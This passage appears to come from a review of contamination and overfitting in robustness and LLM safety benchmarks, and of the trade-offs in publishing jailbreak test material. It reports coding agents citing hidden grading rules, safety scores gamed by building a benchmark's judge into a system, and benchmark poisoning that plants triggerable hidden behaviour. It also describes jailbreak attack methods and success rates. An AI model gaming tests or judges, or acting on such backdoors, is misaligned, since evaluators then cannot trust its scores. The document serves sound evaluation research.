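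*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the method and reduced the error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). For 10,000 test items, ignoring constants, that is a drop from 0.046 to 0.025. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers a competitor with many accounts, each of which gets its own feedback. The number of test items then has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy.

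The Ladder works only if someone controls the feedback. CIFAR-10's test labels and AutoAttack are both public, so developers can score their own models as often as they like before submitting one to RobustBench. The same is true of HarmBench and JailbreakBench. But Blum and Hardt note that developers who use a test set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. This may be why heavy reuse of a test set sometimes does little damage.

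### Rebuilt test sets for image classifiers

The classic check for such damage is to build a new test set the same way as the old one and run the old models on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after both had been used intensively for almost ten years. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and followed the original labelling instructions.

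Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The rankings hardly changed. These are three of the CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Original images | New images | Fall in points | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 times |
| VGG, an older deep network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 2.2 times |
| Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 times |

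Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the drop in accuracy: random variation, models adapted to the old test images, and new images that were slightly harder. Random variation is too small to explain the drop, since it accounts for at most about one point with 10,000 images. Later models lost fewer points than earlier ones. If adaptation were the main cause, they should have lost more, because their developers had more years of test scores to learn from. A straight line fits the CIFAR-10 results well, and each extra point on the old images corresponds to about 1.69 points on the new ones. On ImageNet, it corresponds to about 1.11.

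"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concludes that its new test images were harder than the originals. Accuracies on a test set made of only the easiest candidate images almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet test set. Small choices in cleaning a dataset can therefore change scores by more than ten points.

Whether later models lost less depends on how one measures the loss. The last column shows that the best model's errors grew by the largest factor, so later models did worse on that scale. The stable ranking is stronger evidence against widespread overfitting than the smaller losses are, because it doesn't depend on the scale.

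The closest equivalent for robust accuracy is a test by Croce and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack on models from their collection using the new CIFAR-10 images of Recht and colleagues and two other variants of the dataset. They report a "clear positive correlation" with robust accuracy on the original images, so it is unlikely that the 2021 leaderboard mostly reflected luck with the original test set.

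A correlation across many models doesn't show whether the order holds among close competitors, and 2,000 images are too few to tell. A score near 74% on that many images has a standard error of about one point, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring entries. The comparison also predates the current leading models. Repeating it would be fairly easy, since many of the models are public and 2,000 images take about a fifth of the computation of the full test.

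Even a perfect replication of the test images would not reveal whether models had been tuned to the attack. The MeanSparse models, for example, would probably obstruct AutoAttack's gradients on new images too.

### Safety tests as training data

Few studies measure contamination in safety tests directly, but some papers openly use safety benchmarks for training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains models to respond to a jailbreak as they would to the plain harmful request. It trains on 100 HarmBench requests with jailbroken versions of each, and tests on 100 others in the same format.

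No request appears in both sets, so the model cannot simply remember the test requests. But both sets come from the same collection and use the same format, and familiarity with these could partly explain a good result. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tests a similar method more strictly. It builds 830 to 1,330 training examples from HarmBench, depending on the model, but measures attack success on two other datasets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest.

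Training on one benchmark can also affect scores on others that share its requests. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) states that 45% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests come from AdvBench and from the collection that combines HarmBench with an earlier red-teaming competition. If a model has trained on all 45 of these requests and always refuses them, an attack that succeeds on 40% of the 55 unfamiliar requests will have a measured success rate of only 22%. A model trained only on HarmBench would have seen fewer than 45 of the requests, but the measured rate would still be too low.

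Anyone who reuses a published model therefore needs to know which benchmarks went into its training. Security is another reason to check. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that poisoned benchmark data can raise a model's score while planting a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger.

### A comparison of public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails, classifiers that screen requests before a language model answers them. The test had 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

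Young suggests that developers may have trained some guardrails on public benchmarks or tuned them too closely to the benchmarks' style, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove contamination. The new prompts were designed to be harder. Most present a harmful request in a plausible professional context, while the public JailbreakBench requests are openly harmful. The two sets therefore differ in style as well as novelty.

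Style and difficulty can make a large difference even among public prompts. The average error rate across all the guardrails was between 8.9% and 27.8% for the JailbreakBench categories but 56.9% for a public collection of jailbreaks from real users. Developers may have trained more on JailbreakBench, so this doesn't rule out contamination, but it shows that a large gap between two sets of prompts is weak evidence of contamination.

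The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, with about 500 of 1,300 in the public set and 10 of 145 in the new one. (These counts come from the results by category, because Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total.) A guardrail that lets almost everything through will do well on harmless prompts and so score higher on the public set, even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both.

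Young's overall results make it possible to recalculate the gap for harmful prompts alone. The figures in the last column allow for any possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guardrail | Reported gap | Gap on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 53 to 62 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 3 points at most |

The large gap for Qwen3Guard-8B is real, whatever its cause. The gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts, since the model caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the public set and did about as badly on the new ones. Young's advice to prefer guardrails with small gaps is risky because a guardrail can also have a small gap by performing poorly on both sets.

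To separate the effects of novelty and style, a study would need public and new harmful prompts, with each set written in both a plain and a professional style. If a guardrail did well on plain public prompts but badly on plain new ones of similar difficulty, that would point to contamination or overfitting. Young's comparison lacks the plain new prompts and the public prompts rewritten in a professional style.

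### How near-copies raise scores

Research on general benchmarks shows how a model can benefit from test material without seeing the exact test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic duplicates, training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. Its main experiments use Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public.

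One study split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems, into halves of 125 items and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It barely changed when the model was trained on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR, so a similar topic was not enough to produce the gain. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not rise either, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3's accuracy there was already close to chance.

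In a more realistic test, they mixed in duplicates at 4 per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. But they found no duplicates of MuSR itself in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows the effect such a rate could have, without showing that it occurred in Olmo's own training.

If refusal training works in the same way, then when one safety benchmark is split into a training half and a test half, part of the gain on the test half will not carry over to requests from elsewhere. The effect may not be equally large, because refusing a request is a different task from solving a reasoning problem, and its size varied even among general benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the other.

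Standard filters remove few near-copies. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on pairs they had identified as duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of programming problems, and 0.57% for MBPP, a set of simpler ones. Most filters look for long runs of matching text, which a reworded problem doesn't contain.

Their estimates of how many test items have duplicates are less certain. They report at least one duplicate for 76% of CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem, and call these figures lower bounds because their search was incomplete. But false matches could also make the figures too high. For each test item, they had a language model check 100 candidates from each of several datasets. If the model wrongly accepted just 1% of candidates, independently, it would find a false duplicate among 100 candidates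 for 63% of items that had none. Their first check wrongly accepted up to 5.5% in a manually labelled sample, so the estimates depend heavily on how well their stricter second check removed these errors.

### Detecting recited test items

Models that recite test items provide stronger evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a model some solved examples and one test question, then lets it keep writing after it has answered. If it then writes other questions from the same test, with their correct answers, it has almost certainly seen them in training. A match counts only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all appear in full.

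The study tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. These figures are minimum estimates of the share of problems each model trained on, since a model may have trained on a problem that it doesn't recite.

The study then recalculates each model's score with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks drops from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last of the four. This correction is very harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. Dividing the corrected score by the share of items that ERNIE did not recite gives its accuracy on those items alone:

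| Benchmark | Items recited | Original accuracy | Corrected score | Accuracy on items not recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% (6 of 6) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the items it did not recite. Either it could solve most of the problems anyway, or it had also trained on the items it didn't recite, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations. They prove that test items leaked, but the change in ranking comes mostly from giving no credit for recited items. New questions of the same difficulty would measure the effect of the leak better.

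The method may miss contamination in safety tests. A model can learn from training examples to refuse a request without being able to write the request out. A safety-trained model may also refuse to continue a list of harmful requests.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by where the information comes from:

- Direct contamination means that the test item itself was in the training data, perhaps in other words.
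- Derivative contamination comes from the documents that the test's writers drew on.
- Temporal contamination occurs when a test asks for a prediction but the model has trained on data from after the event.
- Distributional contamination comes from many examples with the same pattern as the test items.
- Acquired contamination occurs during the test, when a system finds the answer in its files or on the web.

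They argue that keeping the test set private prevents only direct contamination. Distributional contamination is a particular concern for jailbreak tests because a model may learn to recognise the usual style of public jailbreaks. Angulo and colleagues suggest choosing a set of harmless alterations before testing and reporting the score with and without them. Acquired contamination matters for agents that attack published defences because an agent with web access could look up an existing critique.

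They also had two outside coders check 41 model reports and evaluation papers, none of which addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document. Their median agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect, so the audit's detailed percentages are unreliable.

### Tuning to a known attack or judge

A defence can overfit to an attack even if its developers have never seen the test items. Maple and colleagues expect this to happen with the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. As developers train for jailbreak resistance, they may increasingly make systems refuse any prompt with the known characteristics of a jailbreak. Such a system would score well on new requests that use the same attacks, but it might also refuse harmless prompts that look similar and miss harmful prompts that look different. The usual remedy is to test the defence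 with an adaptive attack.

Developers can also tune to a judge. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, point out that a developer who has a benchmark's judge can build it into the system and block every response it flags as unsafe. The system then gets a perfect safety score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. Blocking those 90 is a real improvement, but the measured attack success rate drops to zero while 10 harmful responses still get through. Finding those 10 would require a different judge or human labels.

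*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checked whether coding agents mentioned grading rules that were in a benchmark's hidden tests but not in their instructions. An agent that knows these rules can satisfy them without doing the task any better. Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi-K3. The exact rates are uncertain because an automatic judge identified these cases and each task had a single attempt.

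### BenchRisk and the longevity of benchmarks

McGregor and colleagues include the misuse of a judge in BenchRisk, their system for rating how well benchmarks guard against misleading their users. BenchRisk lists 57 possible failures and 196 countermeasures, which they collected from the documentation of 26 language-model benchmarks. The ratings cover comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. Longevity concerns failures that make a benchmark less reliable over time, such as training on test items.

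Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. Countermeasures reduce one or both by a set fraction, and their effects multiply. Risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points equal to the reduction in risk. For example, letting developers run a benchmark an unlimited number of times has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which BenchRisk treats as a 70% reduction in likelihood. The risk drops from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public set of reasoning questions, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure. BenchRisk adds up the points for each quality and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100.

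AILuminate scored 75 on longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, scored 52. The other 24 benchmarks scored between 0 and 28, and the median for all 26 was 5.5. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the goals of academic researchers, who publish their data so that others can reproduce the results. Most of the countermeasures for longevity involve keeping something confidential. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9 on longevity, although its correctness score of 69 was close to the private version's 76. McGregor and colleagues accept that confidentiality can slow research, and they recommend it only for benchmarks meant to guide real-world decisions.

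The longevity scores are expert judgements of risk, and they don't show that any benchmark has lost validity. A public test with a longevity score of 5 may still rank models correctly, as the old CIFAR-10 images did in the study by Recht and colleagues. McGregor and colleagues looked for a link between longevity and how fast models improved on seven benchmarks. They found the slowest improvement on the private version of ARC-AGI, but consider seven benchmarks far too few to support a conclusion. Fast improvement is also ambiguous, because models may really have become better at the task.

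The ratings also vary between raters. When five members of the team separately scored BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.53, which they describe as moderate. Three of the 26 benchmarks share at least one author with BenchRisk: AILuminate, its predecessor MLC 0.5, and BBQ. AILuminate has the highest longevity score and the highest average, but MLC 0.5 scored 21 on longevity and BBQ scored 0, so the team did not simply favour its own work. Raters who worked on neither project still need to confirm AILuminate's lead. BenchRisk did not rate HarmBench or JailbreakBench, the two public jailbreak benchmarks reused most often in the studies above.

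## Cases of withheld, restricted and withdrawn test material

Keeping test material private prevents developers from training on it, but outsiders then have to trust results they cannot repeat. For example, MLCommons published the scores and a detailed account of the method for its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, but withheld the attacks, the rewritten prompts and the judge.

### Results under attack

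Maple and colleagues tested eight language models whose weights are public. Each model first received 264 harmful requests, called seed prompts, with 24 for each of eleven hazards. It then received versions of these prompts rewritten using known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points called the Resilience Gap.

With 24 seeds and eight models, each hazard has 192 plain responses, which makes it possible to recover the counts behind the baseline percentages:

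| Hazard | Unsafe without an attack | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 of 192 (1.56%) | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 of 192 (3.65%) | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 of 192 (5.21%) | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 27 of 192 (14.06%) | 22.66% |
| Sexual content | 39 of 192 (20.31%) | 17.67% |
| All eleven hazards | 234 of 2,112 (11.08%) | 18.65% |

The increase was largest for the hazards that models had handled most safely without an attack. Maple and colleagues explain that models refuse most often on these hazards, so an attack has more refusals to bypass.

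The gap was much larger for small models than for large ones. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. Since all eight models count equally in the overall average, the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5, so the overall rise came entirely from the small models. However, Gemma 4 31B, which had a negative gap, counts as large although its name puts it right at the 31-billion-parameter boundary. Moving it to the small group would lower that group's mean gap to about 16 points or less.

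Version 0.5 of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points. The models, seeds, attacks and judge have all changed since, so the lower figure does not show that models have become safer.

### What MLCommons published and withheld

| Material | Public | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The taxonomy and the average result for most attack categories | The choice of attacks, their code, the rewritten prompts, and which attack went with which seed |
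| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, instructions, thresholds and rule for combining verdicts |
| Results | Each model's overall grade and gap, and results by hazard averaged over all models | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |
| Evidence | None in raw form | Prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records |

MLCommons withholds material for two reasons. First, ready-made prompts and code would reduce the effort and skill an attacker needs, and nobody can centrally repair an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Second, developers could train on the prompts or tune their models to the judge.

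Maple and colleagues treat every publication as irreversible and assess it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all models. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish results for each model, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

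Auditors and researchers authorised by MLCommons may inspect the withheld material under controlled conditions. By the time of publication, one member organisation had reviewed the attack code under this arrangement.

### What outsiders can check

The weights of all eight models are public, but nobody can repeat the attack results without the attacks and the judge. An independent group could run its own test with published attacks from the same categories, but it would struggle to explain any difference in results. Maple and colleagues had this problem themselves when they could not reproduce the success rates reported in some of the original attack papers. They suggest that the definitions of success, the models and the test settings all differed.

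They also disclose a mistake that an outsider could hardly have found. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and a compressed copy of the same model was among the eight they tested. Such prompts may work unusually well on the model that helped write them. Maple and colleagues kept both the attack and the model, and calculated the largest effect the overlap could have had. Let R be the model's unsafe-response rate over all eleven attacks. If every response to the affected attack was unsafe, leaving that attack out would lower the rate by

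R − (11R − 1)/10 = (1 − R)/10

which is 6 points for a model with R = 40%. The disclosure is to their credit, but it also shows that readers depend on the developers to find and report such mistakes.

The judge's published error rates conflict with the benchmark results. Maple and colleagues report that the judge misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. A judge with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of responses, even if all of them were safe. Yet it flagged only 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. It must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than among the 859 human-labelled responses used to measure its errors, perhaps because those responses were unusually hard to judge. The labels are also uncertain, since nine people labelled the first 40 responses but only one person labelled the other 819.

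False flags could account for part of the Resilience Gap. Suppose 5% of responses were truly unsafe both with and without attacks, and the judge caught 83.6% of them. The judge would still produce the two published averages if it wrongly flagged 7.3% of safe responses to plain requests and 15.2% of safe responses to attacks. False flags are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they would not explain why the gap is 21 points in small models and almost zero in large ones. To estimate how much they contribute, outsiders would need the human label and the judge's verdict for each response, and whether the prompt was a plain request or an attack. MLCommons could release that data without any text from the prompts or responses.

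### How 24 seeds limit the detailed scores

The baseline for one model and one hazard rests on 24 responses. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error is 8 points and the 95% margin is about ±16 points, so the measured rate could easily be 5% or 35%. At the same true rate, the margin under attack would be about ±5 points if all 264 responses to the eleven attacks were independent, but still ±16 if the model responded the same way to every rewritten version of a request.

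A table of eight models by eleven hazards would therefore contain many differences due to chance, and readers might use it to rank companies on subjects as serious as child sexual exploitation. MLCommons requires margins of error for such detailed results. Maple and colleagues explain that they cannot yet provide them, because the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts and any margin they calculated would leave out the judge's errors.

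The hazard averages that MLCommons did publish also lack margins of error, and they are based on the same 24 seeds. Averaging over eight models does not remove the error introduced by the choice of requests, because every model received the same ones. For example, the three unsafe responses for violent crimes could have come from three models failing on the same request.

The sampling problem is easy to fix, though reducing the judge's errors will be harder. About 246 seeds per hazard would give a margin of error of ±5 points at a rate of 20%. AILuminate's official set, which MLCommons plans to draw on for version 1.1, has 1,000 prompts per hazard, enough for a margin of ±2.5 points.

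### Models that scored better under attack

Three of the large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without an attack. Maple and colleagues consider several explanations. The models may have recognised the attacks and refused, or misunderstood the rewritten requests and answered harmlessly. The judge may also have missed harmful content in disguised responses. Only recognising and refusing the attacks would be real protection, and the published results don't show which explanations apply.

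The choice of seeds may also have contributed, because requiring unsafe verdicts from at least two screening models favours prompts whose plain form tends to be falsely flagged. This would raise the baseline and make the gap smaller or negative.

A negative average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model has a baseline rate of 12%, and two of the eleven attacks succeed 30% of the time and the other nine 6%. The model appears safer under attack because its average is 10.4%, but an attacker who chooses the best method will succeed 30% of the time. The attacks in the benchmark do vary this much. Averaged over the models, two attack categories produced unsafe responses 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, and four others between 12.0% and 14.9%. Each model's results by category would show whether it has such a weakness, but these are withheld.

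Harmless requests would help separate the other explanations. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to find models that refuse too much. Llama 2 7B refused more than 60% of the harmless requests even without an added defence. If researchers rewrote harmless requests with the same attacks, a model that refused them would be reacting to the form of the prompt rather than its content. Maple and colleagues may test this in future work.

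### Open, private, gated and regenerated tests

Other benchmarks handle the trade-off differently. JailbreakBench publishes complete attack records, while AILuminate has a practice set and a private official set. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents 440 requests spread evenly over 44 topics. Maple and colleagues report that users need permission to download the dataset and that each revision is numbered. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes JBDistill, a program that generates a new set of attack prompts whenever the old one is no longer useful.

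| Arrangement | Repeating a result | Comparison over time | Misuse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench: open records | Open to anyone, if the model is still available | Same prompts, but developers can train on them | Working prompts are public | Low, because others can reuse stored prompts |
| AILuminate: practice and official sets | Only MLCommons can repeat an official score | Sound within a version while the prompts stay private | Official prompts are hard to obtain | High, with paid prompt writers and a permanent testing service |
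| SORRY-Bench: gated and versioned | Open to approved users who know the version | Sound within a version, unless developers train on it | The gate deters casual users, but copies can spread | Low for users, with some work for maintainers |
| JBDistill: regenerated prompts | Exact only with the saved prompts | Rankings mostly carry over, but scores may not | Public code can produce effective prompts | One costly search per version |

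A JailbreakBench record contains the prompt, the response, the verdict, the attack's settings and the number of queries, so later researchers can reuse the prompt without rerunning the attack. GCG needed an average of 256,000 queries per harmful request on Vicuna, while checking whether a new defence stops the resulting prompts takes one query per prompt. Chao and colleagues caution that this check gives only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate, because nobody adapted the prompts to the new defence. They also chose an open-weight judge that agreed with people about as often as GPT-4 did, partly because OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time. Attackers and defenders must not use that judge in their submissions, but the rule is hard to enforce because the judge is publicly available.

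MLCommons drew AILuminate's two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, so comparing a model's scores on them is a simple check for overfitting. If a model's true rate of unsafe responses is 5%, chance alone would rarely make the two results differ by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A much better score on the practice set would therefore suggest that the model's developers had trained on its prompts. The check would miss training that teaches a model the style the two sets share.

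Ghosh and colleagues explain that only 10% of the practice set was freely available when AILuminate came out, with the rest available on request, whereas Maple and colleagues call the whole set public. The official set is not perfectly private, because testing a model through its developer's online service sends the prompts to the developer's servers. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to rotate into the official set, and developers who break its rules risk a permanent ban. For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons tests only open-weight models, which avoids most of this exposure.

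Gating limits who can get a copy of SORRY-Bench, but not what approved users do with it. The main advantage of gating over keeping the set fully private is that many outsiders can work with exactly the same requests. They can also rescore responses quickly, because Xie and colleagues trained a small judge model that matches human verdicts more than 80% of the time and scores a full set of responses in about ten seconds on one graphics processor. Version numbers let the maintainers correct a faulty request without mixing old and new scores, if papers state which version they used.

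JBDistill runs existing attacks on four small open models, collects the resulting prompts and keeps 500 that work on as many of those models as possible. Every tested model then receives the same 500 prompts. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the set without any of the original prompts and compared how the two sets ranked ten models. The rank correlation was 0.822, so 41 of the 45 pairs of models stayed in the same order. The four reversals may be noise, since the original set could not clearly separate 13 of the pairs.

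However, both sets of prompts start from the same 200 HarmBench behaviours, so a model trained to refuse those behaviours in any wording would have an advantage on every version. Scores may also change between versions, because a rebuild that excludes the most effective prompts has to use weaker ones. Running a few unchanged models on both versions would show how much harder or easier the new set is.

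### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Concerns about harm have also led dataset creators to withdraw material that researchers had used for years. Tiny Images contained about 80 million 32-by-32-pixel images, gathered by automatic web searches for nouns from WordNet. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. Its creators took it offline that June and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They did not try to clean it, because the images were too numerous and too small for people to check reliably.

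CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are hand-labelled subsets of Tiny Images, and both remained available after it was withdrawn. The withdrawal mainly affected robustness research that trained on other pictures from the collection. In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues had selected 500,000 of these to supplement the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and other groups adopted the same selection. The RobustBench entry that gained almost nine points from extra real images appeared a few months after the withdrawal, so the selected pictures were still in use.

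Anyone with the weights of a model trained on Tiny Images can still attack it and confirm its score, but retraining it from scratch requires pictures that the dataset's creators asked everyone to delete. To check the CIFAR-10 test set, Recht and colleagues drew new images from Tiny Images so that they would match the originals. Nobody can now collect another sample in the same way without using the withdrawn data.

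Synthetic pictures became the main replacement. In 2021 Sven Gowal and colleagues trained image generators on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and used 100 million of the generated pictures to train a network of the same size as that RobustBench entry. The new network's robust accuracy was 66.10%, compared with 65.87% for the entry, which was trained with extra real pictures. Researchers therefore recovered the lost accuracy within about a year, but they used 200 times as many extra pictures and had to generate them.

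Tiny Images is unlike a jailbreak benchmark because its creators were concerned about offensive content, not attackers. But it supports Maple and colleagues' view that publication is irreversible, because the creators could close their website but could only ask others to delete their copies.

### Arguments for open and restricted release

Chao and colleagues complain that many jailbreak papers are impossible to reproduce because their authors withhold prompts or code, or rely on online models that keep changing. They shared their own attack records with leading AI companies before publishing them. They argue that publication does little harm because the code for most attacks is already public, most of the information that the prompts elicit is available through search engines, and developers can use the prompts to train safer models.

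The first reason is weaker than it looks, because someone who has the code doesn't necessarily have prompts that work. Maple and colleagues ask whether a release materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources that an attack requires, and a tested prompt can reduce all three. Zhang and colleagues argue that releasing the code for JBDistill poses no significant ethical risk because the attacks it uses are already public. But prompts picked at random from its pool succeeded 53.1% of the time on average, compared with 81.8% for those it selected as most effective, so the selection step adds something that the public attacks don't provide on their own.

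The second reason holds for many of the harms in JailbreakBench, but HarmBench includes requests chosen because a search engine would be unlikely to answer them. The reason also becomes less convincing as models learn to give help that people can't easily find elsewhere. Maple and colleagues single out indiscriminate weapons because specialised knowledge is a major barrier to making them.

Training on published attacks may make a model safer, but it also spoils those attacks as a test. Supporters of restriction can accept this benefit and still want separate material for testing. Supporters of openness can reply that keeping tests private protects them only partly, since developers can train on similar prompts, and that public tests, such as the original CIFAR-10 images, do not always lose their value.

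The dispute over verification is harder to settle because MLCommons, which offers controlled access in place of publication, decides who gets access. Google DeepMind staff contributed to the benchmark, and Google developed two of the eight models tested. These ties do not show bias, but they are a good reason to let people with no connection to MLCommons or the tested companies rerun the benchmark and publish the results. MLCommons could also publish retired prompts. That would let outsiders check old results without spoiling the current test, although the prompts might still work on older open-weight models.

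Neither side bases its argument on documented misuse. Maple and colleagues support their concerns about misuse with research on disclosing security weaknesses, not with cases in which someone used benchmark prompts to cause harm. Chao and colleagues come closest to describing real-world use when they test a popular jailbreak from a public website. It succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they think OpenAI had probably blocked it because of its popularity. If so, many people had used it, but its popularity does not show how many intended harm. The case also suggests that publicity can lead a company to fix a weakness in a model it controls.

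The benefits of release are easier to observe than the harms. Within two months of JailbreakBench's first version, other researchers had used its prompts, requests and judge, and reported this in their papers. Someone who misuses a prompt has no reason to report it. AI companies could count how often released prompts appear in their usage logs before and after publication, but they would then have to separate researchers' tests from real attempts to cause harm, and count how often the model gave useful help. They would still miss misuse of open-weight models on private computers, which no company logs.
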